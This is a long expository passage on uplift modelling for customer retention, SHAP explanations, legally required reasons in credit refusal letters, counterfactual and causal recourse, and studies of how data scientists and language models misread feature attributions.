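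An earlier trial at a pay-television company had also reduced churn. Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that its result may differ from the South American one because of the type of contract. A prepaid customer can leave by letting her credit run out, while the television customers had to pay a penalty to leave during a contract. The households in the new trial also signed up for lock-in periods, so the type of contract may help explain their result too. The mobile operator's calls also told every customer that she was on the wrong plan, while callers in the new trial reassured the households that seemed content.

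The calls changed several things at once, so the trial can't show which change kept people. Between 30 days before and 30 days after the start of the trial, bills fell by about $2.80 a month for households on the calling list and by $1.60 for the others. The time left on the contract grew by about 110 days for households on the list and by 38 days for the others. This gives some support to the idea that longer contracts keep people, but some households may only have postponed leaving.

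The trial also can't show whether the company called the right households. All the households in these comparisons had a high predicted risk, so nobody knows how many customers the same calls would have saved among lower-risk households.

### Who will respond

In *Media companies are targeting the wrong readers with retention efforts*, an article from the news publishers' association INMA, Ascarza argues that retention teams should ask "who is going to be more receptive or less receptive to my intervention" instead of who is likely to leave.

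The quantity that answers this is uplift, the change in one customer's chance of an outcome caused by a given action. For a customer with features x and an offer meant to prevent churn, it is:

uplift(x) = P(leaves | no offer, x) − P(leaves | offer, x)

A positive uplift means the offer keeps people, and a negative one means it drives them away. Suppose a company has two kinds of customers, new and established, and can send an offer that costs €10 per customer.

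| | New customers | Established customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave without the offer | 80% | 40% |
| Leave with the offer | 78% | 25% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 15 points |
| Customers saved per 1,000 offers | 20 | 150 |
| Cost per customer saved | €500 | €67 |

A company that used a churn model to choose who gets the offers would send them to the new customers, because they have the higher risk. It would retain more than seven times as many customers by sending the offers to the established ones.

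*Uplift Modelling for Retention*, a paper by Stochastic Solutions, a company in the field, calls customers "persuadables" if they stay because of the campaign, "sleeping dogs" if they leave because of it, and "immovables" if they do the same thing either way. It notes that the customers at highest risk of leaving are often among the hardest to save. An experiment measures only the net effect, which is the number of persuadables minus the number of sleeping dogs. Among 1,000 established customers, a net 150 saved could be 150 persuadables and no sleeping dogs, or 200 persuadables and 50 sleeping dogs.

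A company can still estimate uplift for groups of similar customers:

1. It draws a random sample of customers, sends the offer to a random half of them and waits to see who leaves.
2. It trains a model to predict uplift from the features. The simplest way is to train one churn model on the customers who got the offer and another on those who didn't, and subtract the first prediction from the second. An alternative is an uplift tree, which looks for splits that separate strong responses to the offer from weak ones.
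3. It applies the model to the rest of its customers and sends the offer to those with the highest predicted uplift.

The lottery in step 1 is essential because if sales staff had chosen who got the offer, the two halves would have differed in other ways, as customers with and without discounts did in the simulated subscription business.

Uplift is harder to estimate than risk because it is a difference between two rates, each with its own error. With 1,000 customers in each half, the estimated uplift for new customers would have a standard error of 1.8 points, nearly as large as the true uplift of 2. The error for established customers would be similar, but small compared with their uplift of 15 points. Reducing the error for new customers to half a point would take about 13,000 people in each half. Subtracting the predictions of two churn models can be even less accurate, because each model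 mostly fits patterns in who leaves, and small mistakes in either one can be larger than the difference between them.

Ascarza's 2018 article *Retention Futility* compared targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their response to an offer. It draws on two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some of its customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza then used random forests to model how the response varied with what the companies already knew about their customers.

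According to the American Marketing Association, targeting customers by response instead of risk cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, and in some cases offers to the customers at highest risk increased churn. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's Retention Futility* that the comparison of the two targeting rules is a simulation based on data from the two experiments, since the companies did not run a separate campaign under each rule.

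Such a simulation is possible because the companies assigned the offers at random. An analyst can take, for example, the 30% of customers with the highest predicted risk and compare the share who left among those who got the offer with the share among those who didn't. The difference estimates what a campaign aimed only at those customers would have achieved. Repeating the calculation for the 30% with the highest predicted uplift lets the analyst compare the two ways of choosing customers. The calculation should use customers whose data didn't train the uplift model, or the model will look better than it is.

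These results do not conflict with the household trial, because targeting by risk can save customers, as it did there, and still save fewer than targeting by response would. But two experiments are too few to show how large the advantage of targeting by response usually is. It should shrink when the customers at highest risk are also the most responsive.

The customers with the highest uplift are not always the most profitable to target. Lemmens and Gupta, in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, therefore rank customers by the profit an offer adds, taking into account its cost and what the customer will spend later. If each new customer in the example is worth €1,000 and each established customer €100, an offer adds on average 0.02 × 1,000 − 10 = €10 for a new customer and 0.15 × 100 − 10 = €5 for an established one. The new customers are then the better target, although the offer saves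 far fewer of them. Lemmens and Gupta tested their method in two field experiments.

### SHAP values for an uplift model

An analyst can compute SHAP values for an uplift model in the same way as for a churn model, but they explain the predicted effect of the offer instead of the predicted risk of leaving. Suppose the company in the example has equal numbers of new and established customers, and tenure is the only feature in both models. Without the offer, a new customer's risk of leaving is 80% and the average is 60%, so the churn model's SHAP value for her tenure is +20 points. The offer reduces her risk by 2 points, compared with an average of 8.5, so the uplift model's SHAP value for her tenure is −6.5 points.

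The two explanations are connected when the uplift model is a difference between two churn models. SHAP values subtract in the same way as predictions do, provided that both models use the same background data. For customers who got the offer, the average risk is 51.5%, and the SHAP value for a new customer's tenure is +26.5. Subtracting this from +20 gives −6.5. (Both models have to give probabilities, because a difference in log-odds is not the number of customers saved.)

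The SHAP values of an uplift model show which features lead it to predict a strong response to a particular offer. If the model predicts a strong response mainly for customers whose records contain an obvious error, for example, a retention team can correct the records before spending any money.

The uplift model's SHAP values do not show what would happen if a feature changed, because the experiment randomly assigned the offer, not the features. Suppose people who pay by electronic check respond strongly to a bill credit because they read their bills closely. The model would give payment by electronic check a large positive SHAP value. But moving these customers to automatic payment would not make them respond more strongly, and it might make them respond less if they stopped reading their bills.

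The company can still use payment by electronic check to choose who gets the credit, because it only needs to know which customers respond, not why. A hidden confounder doesn't invalidate this use, because the offer was assigned by lottery.

SHAP values from an uplift model apply only to the offer tested in the pilot. A customer who ignores a bill credit might respond to a faster connection, but an analyst can learn this only from a pilot that includes the faster connection. The SHAP values also explain the model's estimate of uplift, which may be mostly noise when the pilot is small. An analyst can check a churn model by waiting to see who leaves, but she can never observe one customer's true uplift. She can check uplift only for groups, by comparing the share of customers with a high predicted uplift who leave with and without the offer.

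### Choosing what to test

Attributions from an ordinary churn model are still useful before a pilot, when the company has to decide which offers to include. In *Explainability*, an article about Microsoft's customer analytics software, Gutierrez Munoz, Guy and Kellaway recommend using them to find data errors and patterns that can inform next steps. These uses are reasonable, but their example shows how easy it is to slip into causal wording. They write that a high number of support interactions might "make a customer more likely to churn by 13%", but the 13% describes the effect on the model's score.

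A safer way to use the same finding is to list several reasons why customers who contact support might leave, then look for an action that would work for only one of them. If unsolved problems drive people away, a follow-up call after each complaint should help. If the contacts are only a sign that a customer has found a better deal, the call will do little and a price cut might help. The company can randomly assign customers who have contacted support to get a follow-up call, a price cut, or neither.

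A company could test each entry in Gaddamwar's table the same way. For electronic checks, it would offer the reward to a random half of the customers who pay this way and count everyone who leaves in each half, including those who ignored the reward. Suppose a tenth of the customers offered the reward take it and become 10 points less likely to leave. Churn in that half then falls by only one point, from 45.3% to 44.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need about 39,000 customers in each half, more than ten times as many in total as the IBM dataset contains. Such tests are expensive, so a company can run only a few, and a short list of candidates is useful.

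A SHAP ranking can leave good candidates off that list. In the study by Mismar and colleagues, 65% of the features described the phone network, but none of these was among the ten most important. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean network quality is unimportant, because the data were averages for whole cell sites and didn't show what each subscriber experienced. An index of each subscriber's experience, calculated from network measurements, ranked second. An operator that tested only the highest-ranked commercial features might never try fixing the network where its customers have the most trouble.

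Some effective actions don't correspond to any customer feature. In an earlier pay-television trial described by Godinho de Matos and colleagues, Burez and Van den Poel offered customers at high risk of leaving an invitation to an event, free cinema tickets or a satisfaction survey. All three reduced churn, and the survey was the most profitable because it cost little.

In their own trial, Godinho de Matos and colleagues also had the call centre ring the friends of some households that were likely to leave, defining friends as households that regularly phoned each other. Calling only the friends had no effect. Calling both groups cut the likely leavers' churn by 1.3 points more than calling the likely leavers alone, and raised their estimated long-term value by 6.4% instead of 2.1%. The likely leavers got the same offers at the same rate whether or not the company called their friends, so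 the extra effect came from something that no column about the household itself would have recorded.

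## The reasons given to people refused credit

A company can test an offer to keep a customer before relying on a SHAP value, but a person refused a loan receives only a letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require that letter to give reasons. They also cover cuts in credit lines and other unfavourable changes. Lenders that use boosted trees often take the reasons from SHAP values, so whether a letter is lawful can depend on choices such as the background data used to compute them.

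### What the letter has to contain

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and it must give her the principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she has a right to them. The reasons have to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to repayment, such as "age of automobile". It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four.

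If an automatic rule caused the refusal, such as one against recent bankruptcies, the letter must name that factor. If the lender scores applications first and an employee then reviews the ones that pass, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. According to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research centre FinRegLab developed in discussions with large banks, it is not enough to write that an applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or scored too low.

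The requirement to name factors actually scored affects which version of SHAP a lender can use. For Maria, the earlier loan applicant, conditional SHAP gave half of the attribution to job loss, which the lender's model ignored. A letter that named job loss would give her a reason the lender never used. Marginal SHAP attributes nothing to features the model ignores, so it fits the rule better.

### Compared with whom?

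A letter can list only a few factors, so the lender needs a way to rank them. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average can be taken over people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or over all applicants. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

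Rosa, an invented applicant, scores 20 points for payment history and 30 for debts, where more points mean a lower risk. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone with at least 74.

| | Payment history | Debts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Rosa's shortfall | **15** | 10 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 45 | 70 |
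| Rosa's shortfall | 5 | **15** | 20 |

Rosa's main reason for refusal is her payment history when compared with people who narrowly got a loan from this lender, and her debts when compared with the typical applicant. The commentary accepts both comparisons. The reason changes because people who narrowly got a loan had better payment histories than the typical applicant but scored worse on debts.

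The shortfalls are marginal SHAP values with the sign reversed, because the model adds up points. Choosing between the two official methods therefore means choosing the background data, as in Maria's case.

Rosa's letter can list both factors, so the comparison group affects only their order. A lender with 12 factors has to leave out eight, and the comparison group then determines which ones the applicant isn't told about. Under the commentary, lenders can also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these two, which gives them considerable discretion when the two disagree.

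Comparing Rosa with people just above the pass mark has an advantage, because matching their averages on both factors would raise her score to 75 and get her the loan. If she matched the average applicant on both, she would score 70 and the lender would still refuse her. But closing the gap on her main reason alone would raise her score to only 65 under either method.

### From a boosted tree to four reasons

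A boosted-tree model doesn't assign points to each factor, because a single leaf can depend on several features. FinRegLab describes how lenders have dealt with this. Some early adopters trained a second, linear model to imitate the first and used it to explain decisions. FinRegLab considers such proxy models too inaccurate for refusal letters. Other lenders restrict the model so that people can understand it directly, for example by requiring that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. A growing number leave the model complex and compute Shapley values for each applicant, often with the SHAP package.

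The lender then has to turn the features with the largest contributions to risk into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A model may have hundreds of features that record nearly the same things, so many lenders add up the contributions of related features before ranking them.

Grouping related features can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose an applicant's SHAP values, in log-odds of default, are +0.30 for the share of her card limit in use, +0.20 for late card payments, +0.15 for late car payments and +0.15 for late mortgage payments. Ranked separately, card use comes first. If the lender combines the late payments, they total +0.50 and come first. Grouping can also hide a reason. If recent late payments add 0.4 and a clean earlier record subtracts 0.4, the combined "payment history" contributes zero and is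 left out of the refusal letter, even though the recent late payments raised her predicted risk more than any other feature.

FinRegLab gives an example of the trade-off between specific and broad wording. The reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps a person who never had such a delinquency spot the error. But it may lead someone else to pay her mortgage ahead of her other debts, even though falling behind on those would hurt her score just as much. Some lenders therefore choose a broader phrase such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

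### Testing the tools on 3,000 applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess, 2023) tested whether explanation tools find the features that matter for a refusal. The study used a national credit bureau's records on people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. It trained four models to predict serious payment trouble within two years: a logistic regression and a small neural network with few features, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network with 652 features. It sampled 3,000 applicants with a default risk above 10% under the XGBoost model and treated them as refused.

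Five technology companies named the four features that drove each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. Four of the nine sets of explanations used the features that raised the predicted risk most, meaning those with the largest positive SHAP values. Two ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values. The other three used LIME, which fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant.

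Nobody knew the correct reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four features explain the refusal, the model should rarely approve them. In the second, they changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table shows average results for the two complex models.

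| How the tool chose four features | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted default risk | Refusals overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best SHAP tools did far better than chance. LIME did only slightly better than chance in the first test and no better in the second, and changing the features LIME named even raised the predicted risk on average. The two tools that ranked by absolute SHAP value let through 15% to 24% of similar applicants. Absolute values suit a global ranking, but in a refusal letter they can produce a false reason, because they can pick a feature that lowered the applicant's risk, such as a long credit history.

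The choice of tool mattered less for the logistic regression, where LIME overturned 16% of refusals and the best SHAP tools 9%.

Even tools that passed the first test disagreed about individuals. When two of the four best SHAP tools explained the same complex model's refusal of the same person, they had on average 1.8 of the four features in common. This rose to about 2.3 when the researchers counted features from the same broad category, such as credit limits or loan balances, as a match. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could therefore send letters that mostly overlap in theme but differ in detail. (Retraining the model can change the reasons too, as the simulated loan applications in an earlier section showed.)

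The study did not examine the letters themselves. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so the companies couldn't translate features into reason codes, and nobody tested whether the grouping and wording preserved the accuracy of the SHAP values. The models were also less refined than those a lender would deploy. The results support using positive SHAP values as a starting point, but a lender would still need to test its own model and reason codes.

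### The American rules in 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (June 2022) states that lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that a lender may tick a box on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms only if that box is specific and gives a principal reason for the refusal.

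The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the bureau would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. He gave general reasons, including a policy of issuing guidance only when it reduces the burden on companies, and did not criticise either circular specifically.

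Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. The Act and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, and the commentary still requires them to match the factors the lender scored. Congress and the bureau made no exception for complex models. But the bureau announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law strictly requires, which leaves more enforcement to other federal agencies and the states.

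The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) says the changes concern disparate impact (the unequal effect of a neutral rule on protected groups), special credit programmes and deadlines for small-business lending. The commentary still contained both comparison methods in August.

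Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms on 5 May 2026. The description matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 so closely that the number and date may be wrong, and a lender should confirm in the Federal Register that the new circular exists before relying on it.

Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. Seeing all the data would help Rosa find a payment that her bank recorded wrongly, but she still would not know which of several hundred entries mattered most.

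### A European ruling on a ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the assessment worked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and the dispute over what this phrase means reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

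The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, does not meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company argues that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests.

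Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the article relies on the definition of a high-risk system, so under that timetable applicants might not be able to use it against a lender before December 2027. The right recognised in the Austrian case comes from the GDPR and doesn't depend on either date.

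### What "debts" on a letter can mean

Suppose Rosa's letter gives "debts" as the main reason. She could take this as any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her debts lowered her score | An attribution and a comparison group | US law requires the lender to name the factor |
| Lower debts would raise her score | The model's output for a changed application | The EU court suggested this kind of information could be enough |
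| Lower debts would make her likelier to repay | An experiment, or a causal analysis of repayment | Neither law requires this |

A factor can lower an applicant's score even if the applicant can do nothing about it. A bankruptcy stays on a credit record for years, and the lender still has to name it if it was a principal reason for the refusal. FinRegLab avoids the word "actionability" because it could suggest that applicants can fix every reason they are given.

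Blattner and Spiess compared the features that the companies named as drivers of each refusal with the changes that the companies said could get the applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, a company's two lists for the same person typically had one feature in common, and for 37% of applicants they had none. An applicant who uses the reasons in her letter to decide what to change will often work on the wrong things.

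### The smallest change that would get a yes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, gives the example "If income were $5,000 higher, the loan would be approved". The usual method searches for the changed application x′ that is closest to the real one, x, among all those that pass:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

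Here f is the model's score, t is the pass mark, and the distance measures how much has changed. The software can check the result exactly by running the model on x′. Rosa's lender could truthfully tell her that 24 more points on debts would have been enough.

The explanation depends on how the lender measures distance and which features it allows to change. Without restrictions, the search may suggest that the applicant become younger or erase an old default. In the tests by Blattner and Spiess, the companies knew which features could change within a year, in what direction, and how much they usually changed. For the logistic regression, their tools proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, which got 80% of applicants approved. For XGBoost, they proposed 62 changes and got 36% approved. The most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved but needed 235 changes per person. A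 quarter of the changes proposed for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. The tools also rarely agreed, and for 88% of applicants, two tools had no proposed feature in common.

Part of the difficulty comes from the sample, since some of the 3,000 people were far above the 10% limit. Blattner and Spiess also point to a problem that better search methods can't solve. The tools changed features in a table, but in life one change leads to others. For example, somebody may pay down her credit cards with a personal loan, and her score may then hardly move. Predicting this requires causal knowledge about her finances that the credit model doesn't have.

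### Recourse with a causal model

Recourse means steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that the search should be over actions instead of changed applications:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x after doing a) ≥ t

In one example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings reaches only $200,000. She would qualify with either $5,000 more in savings or a salary of $100,000, if the other stayed the same.

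Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount that stays the same when their salary changes. Her personal amount is $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to $25,500 plus $2,500, or $28,000. Her total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough instead of $25,000. The counterfactual explanation overstated the raise she needed because it left out the effect of the raise on her savings.

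The advice can fail if the assumed causal model is wrong. If she saves only 10% of the extra salary, she reaches $215,000 and the lender refuses her again. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, showed that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations. They suggested choosing actions that succeed with high probability instead. A counterfactual explanation is a safer statement about the model because it needs no causal assumptions, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to do.

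### A higher score without better repayment

Causal recourse of this kind still aims only at the lender's approval. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, object that some actions win approval without changing the outcome the model predicts, which here is repayment. A lender that recommends such actions teaches applicants to game its model.

Rosa could do this with one phone call. Suppose she owes $4,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she uses 90% of it. The lender gives 30 points for debts at 90% and 55 at 30%. There are at least two ways for her to reach 30%:

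- She asks the card company to raise her limit to $15,000. She still owes $4,500 and earns what she did before.
- She pays off $3,000, over time, from her wages. At 20% interest this saves her $600 a year, which she can put towards the new loan.

Rosa can raise her score from 50 to 75, one point above the pass mark, by repaying some of her card debt or by getting a higher card limit. Only the repayment clearly makes her better able to pay the lender back. A higher limit might help her through an emergency or tempt her to borrow more, and the credit model can't predict which. Either action reduces the share of her limit in use to the same value, so the model gives her the same score and the same SHAP values. She could follow a letter's advice to use less of her card limit by taking either action.

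The difference matters to the lender as well. Suppose 90% of people who use 30% of their credit limit repay, compared with 80% of those who use 90%. Some of the heavier users then learn to reach 30% by raising their limits, but still repay at their old rate. Once they make up half of the 30% group, its repayment rate falls to 85%. A retrained model would give fewer points for low card use, and people who had paid down their debts would lose some of the benefit.

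König and colleagues therefore change the condition on the action. Instead of requiring that the model approve the applicant, they require that she become likely enough to repay:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(repays | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

The threshold γ is the minimum probability of repayment that a recommendation must achieve. Raising the card limit fails this condition if the limit has no effect on repayment, however much it raises the score. With correct causal knowledge, a lender can build a decision system that stays accurate after people have acted on its advice. Applicants who become more likely to repay can then also expect approval.

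Most lenders lack the data to tell whether paying down debt would make refused applicants more likely to repay, because they see whether people repay only if they lend to them. In the training data that Blattner and Spiess used, 142,033 of 312,715 applicants had no repayment outcome, mostly because a lender had refused them. Records of approved borrowers who paid down their cards aren't enough either, since people who manage to do that may be more careful with money. To find out, a lender could offer a random half of refused applicants help paying down their debt, then lend to people in both halves and compare their repayment. The lender would lose money on some of those loans, and no law requires it to run the experiment.

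## How people and language models read the scores

Readers need to know that a SHAP chart can't show whether a feature causes the outcome. Researchers have tested how data scientists and members of the public read importance scores and, more recently, how language models describe them.

### Data scientists and the age of 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 census records which Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Five of them had SHAP charts of a LightGBM model. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so plotting the curves shows exactly how the model uses each feature. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

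The researchers had planted errors in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The models then predicted unusually high incomes at 38. When the researchers asked how age related to income, only 4 of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

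Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same models. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These participants found the model less reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. One person with the scrambled SHAP charts wrote that the result "makes actual sense". Another, with genuine SHAP charts, noticed that the model favoured widowed people and explained that they were more likely to inherit assets. The charts contained nothing about inheritance, so the participant had supplied a cause to fit the score.

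These remarks are examples of people inventing causes, but the survey did not measure how often this happens, because it did not ask whether any feature caused income. It did ask questions with known answers, such as which feature ranked third, and people with GAM plots answered these more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP charts. Despite the tutorials, few participants in either group could accurately describe what the charts showed. GAM plots may be easier to read, but they don't show causes any better, since a GAM trained on the altered ages also has a spike at 38.

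### What a bar chart leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom; no knowledge of medicine or AI was required. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of global feature importance, for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and BMI. They judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer.

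Readers could check one of the statements against the bar chart, for example that glucose was the most important feature. The other was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Nobody could tell this from the chart, because the bars showed only how important each feature was, not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

People understood the bar chart better than a counterfactual explanation or a display of the model itself, but they were also more likely to accept a claim that the chart could not support. Across the study, participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

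Some of them may have answered from general knowledge, since a link between BMI and disease is plausible. Managers probably do the same with churn charts, because they already believe that complaints drive customers away. The study did not use SHAP values, and its trick statement concerned the model's prediction, not the disease itself. It therefore shows that people add information to a simple chart, but it does not measure how often they add a causal effect. (The 34-person survey of small trees asked only how people would divide credit, not what they would infer from it.)

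### Three claims from published papers

Researchers make similar mistakes in print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three causal claims from published applied papers and says that no standard attribution method supports them without strong further assumptions. It doesn't name or count the papers, so it doesn't show how common the claims are. Cases from earlier sections show how each claim can be false and how to replace it with a true one.

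| Unsupported claim | Where it fails | A true sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature caused the prediction | In Model C, SHAP credits the complaint with 0.25 points, but the score would still be 1 without the complaint | "Her score is 0.25 above the average, and SHAP credits the complaint with all of that difference." |
| Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value | In Model B, the complaint has a SHAP value of 35, but removing it lowers the score by 90 | "If we change the complaint field to 'no' and rerun the model, her score falls from 90 to 0." |
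| One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon | In the simulated subscription business, bug reports outrank the economy but have no effect on renewal | "Bug reports move this model's predictions more than the economy does." |

The first true sentence should also specify whose average it uses, and the second requires rerunning the model. The third needs the words "this model's" because a retrained model may rank the features differently.

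### Language models that guess the reasons

A lender can have a language model write the explanation, either by giving it the SHAP values to put into words or by letting it work out the reasons itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The study used 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features to build an XGBoost model and a logistic regression. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have newer successors, on 500 of the loans.

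In the first test, the prompt included the ranking of features from SHAP or, for the logistic regression, from its coefficients. The language models only had to return the ranking as a list. They made one mistake in 3,000 lists, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature name.

In the second test, the prompt gave the applicant's data, the predicted probability of default and the loan's actual outcome, but no ranking. The language models had to name the four most important features. The table shows how many of these were also among SHAP's top four for the XGBoost model.

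| Language model | No examples in the prompt | Two worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% |

The best result is only about 1.5 features out of four. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, two good SHAP tools shared 1.8 features on average, although they had 652 to choose from.

A more capable language model would probably not solve this problem, because the prompt contains almost no information about how XGBoost reached its score. Two models can give a customer the same score for different reasons, as the shop's late-parcels and complaint models did, and nobody could tell from her data and the score which model had produced the score. A language model could find the reasons only if it had access to the credit model and could compute SHAP values itself.

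AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used three small open language models as credit scorers. They gave the models the 21 features of each loan, without any training examples, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. LightGBM, which they trained on about 317,000 LendingClub loans, scored 0.73 at ranking repaid loans above defaults. Gemma 2 scored 0.67, Llama 3.1 scored 0.65 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.61.

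They then computed SHAP values for all four models on 250 loans. LightGBM relied most on the loan's sub-grade, a risk rating from A1 to G5, while the language models relied most on its grade, from A to G. This difference may mean little because the sub-grade contains the grade.

A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in all three language models. The language models' result fits the common-sense view that lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM already has the sub-grade as a measure of risk, so the interest rate may play a different role there. Neither result shows what would happen if the lender charged the same borrower a higher rate.

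AlMarri and colleagues also asked each language model whether individual features would help or hurt an application. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts. But according to Gemma's SHAP values, high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment. The question didn't include an application, so Gemma's answer may reflect general text about lending more than its own scoring. The SHAP values were rough estimates from only four random orders of the features per loan.

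### Stories written from SHAP values

A language model can describe SHAP values wrongly even when it receives them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this with data on credit, staff turnover, school results and law school admissions. They trained a random forest for each dataset and picked 100 people with unfavourable predictions, which they linked to decisions such as refusing a loan. Five language models then wrote an explanation for each person, using the person's data and the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values.

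The researchers describe these narratives as stories that link features by cause and effect. SHAP values contain no information about how one feature affects another, so the language model has to supply those links.

The rate at which the five models got a feature's direction wrong ranged from 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28.8% for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4.1 at 5.6%, Mistral Large at 10.3% and Ministral 14B at 23.8%. In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

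The prompts probably contributed to this. As with refusal letters, ranking by absolute value can pick features in the person's favour. In a third of the school cases, all three features pointed towards passing, but the language model still had to explain why the student needed remedial classes. Both Mistral models responded by describing strengths as risks. Some narratives included the line "you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

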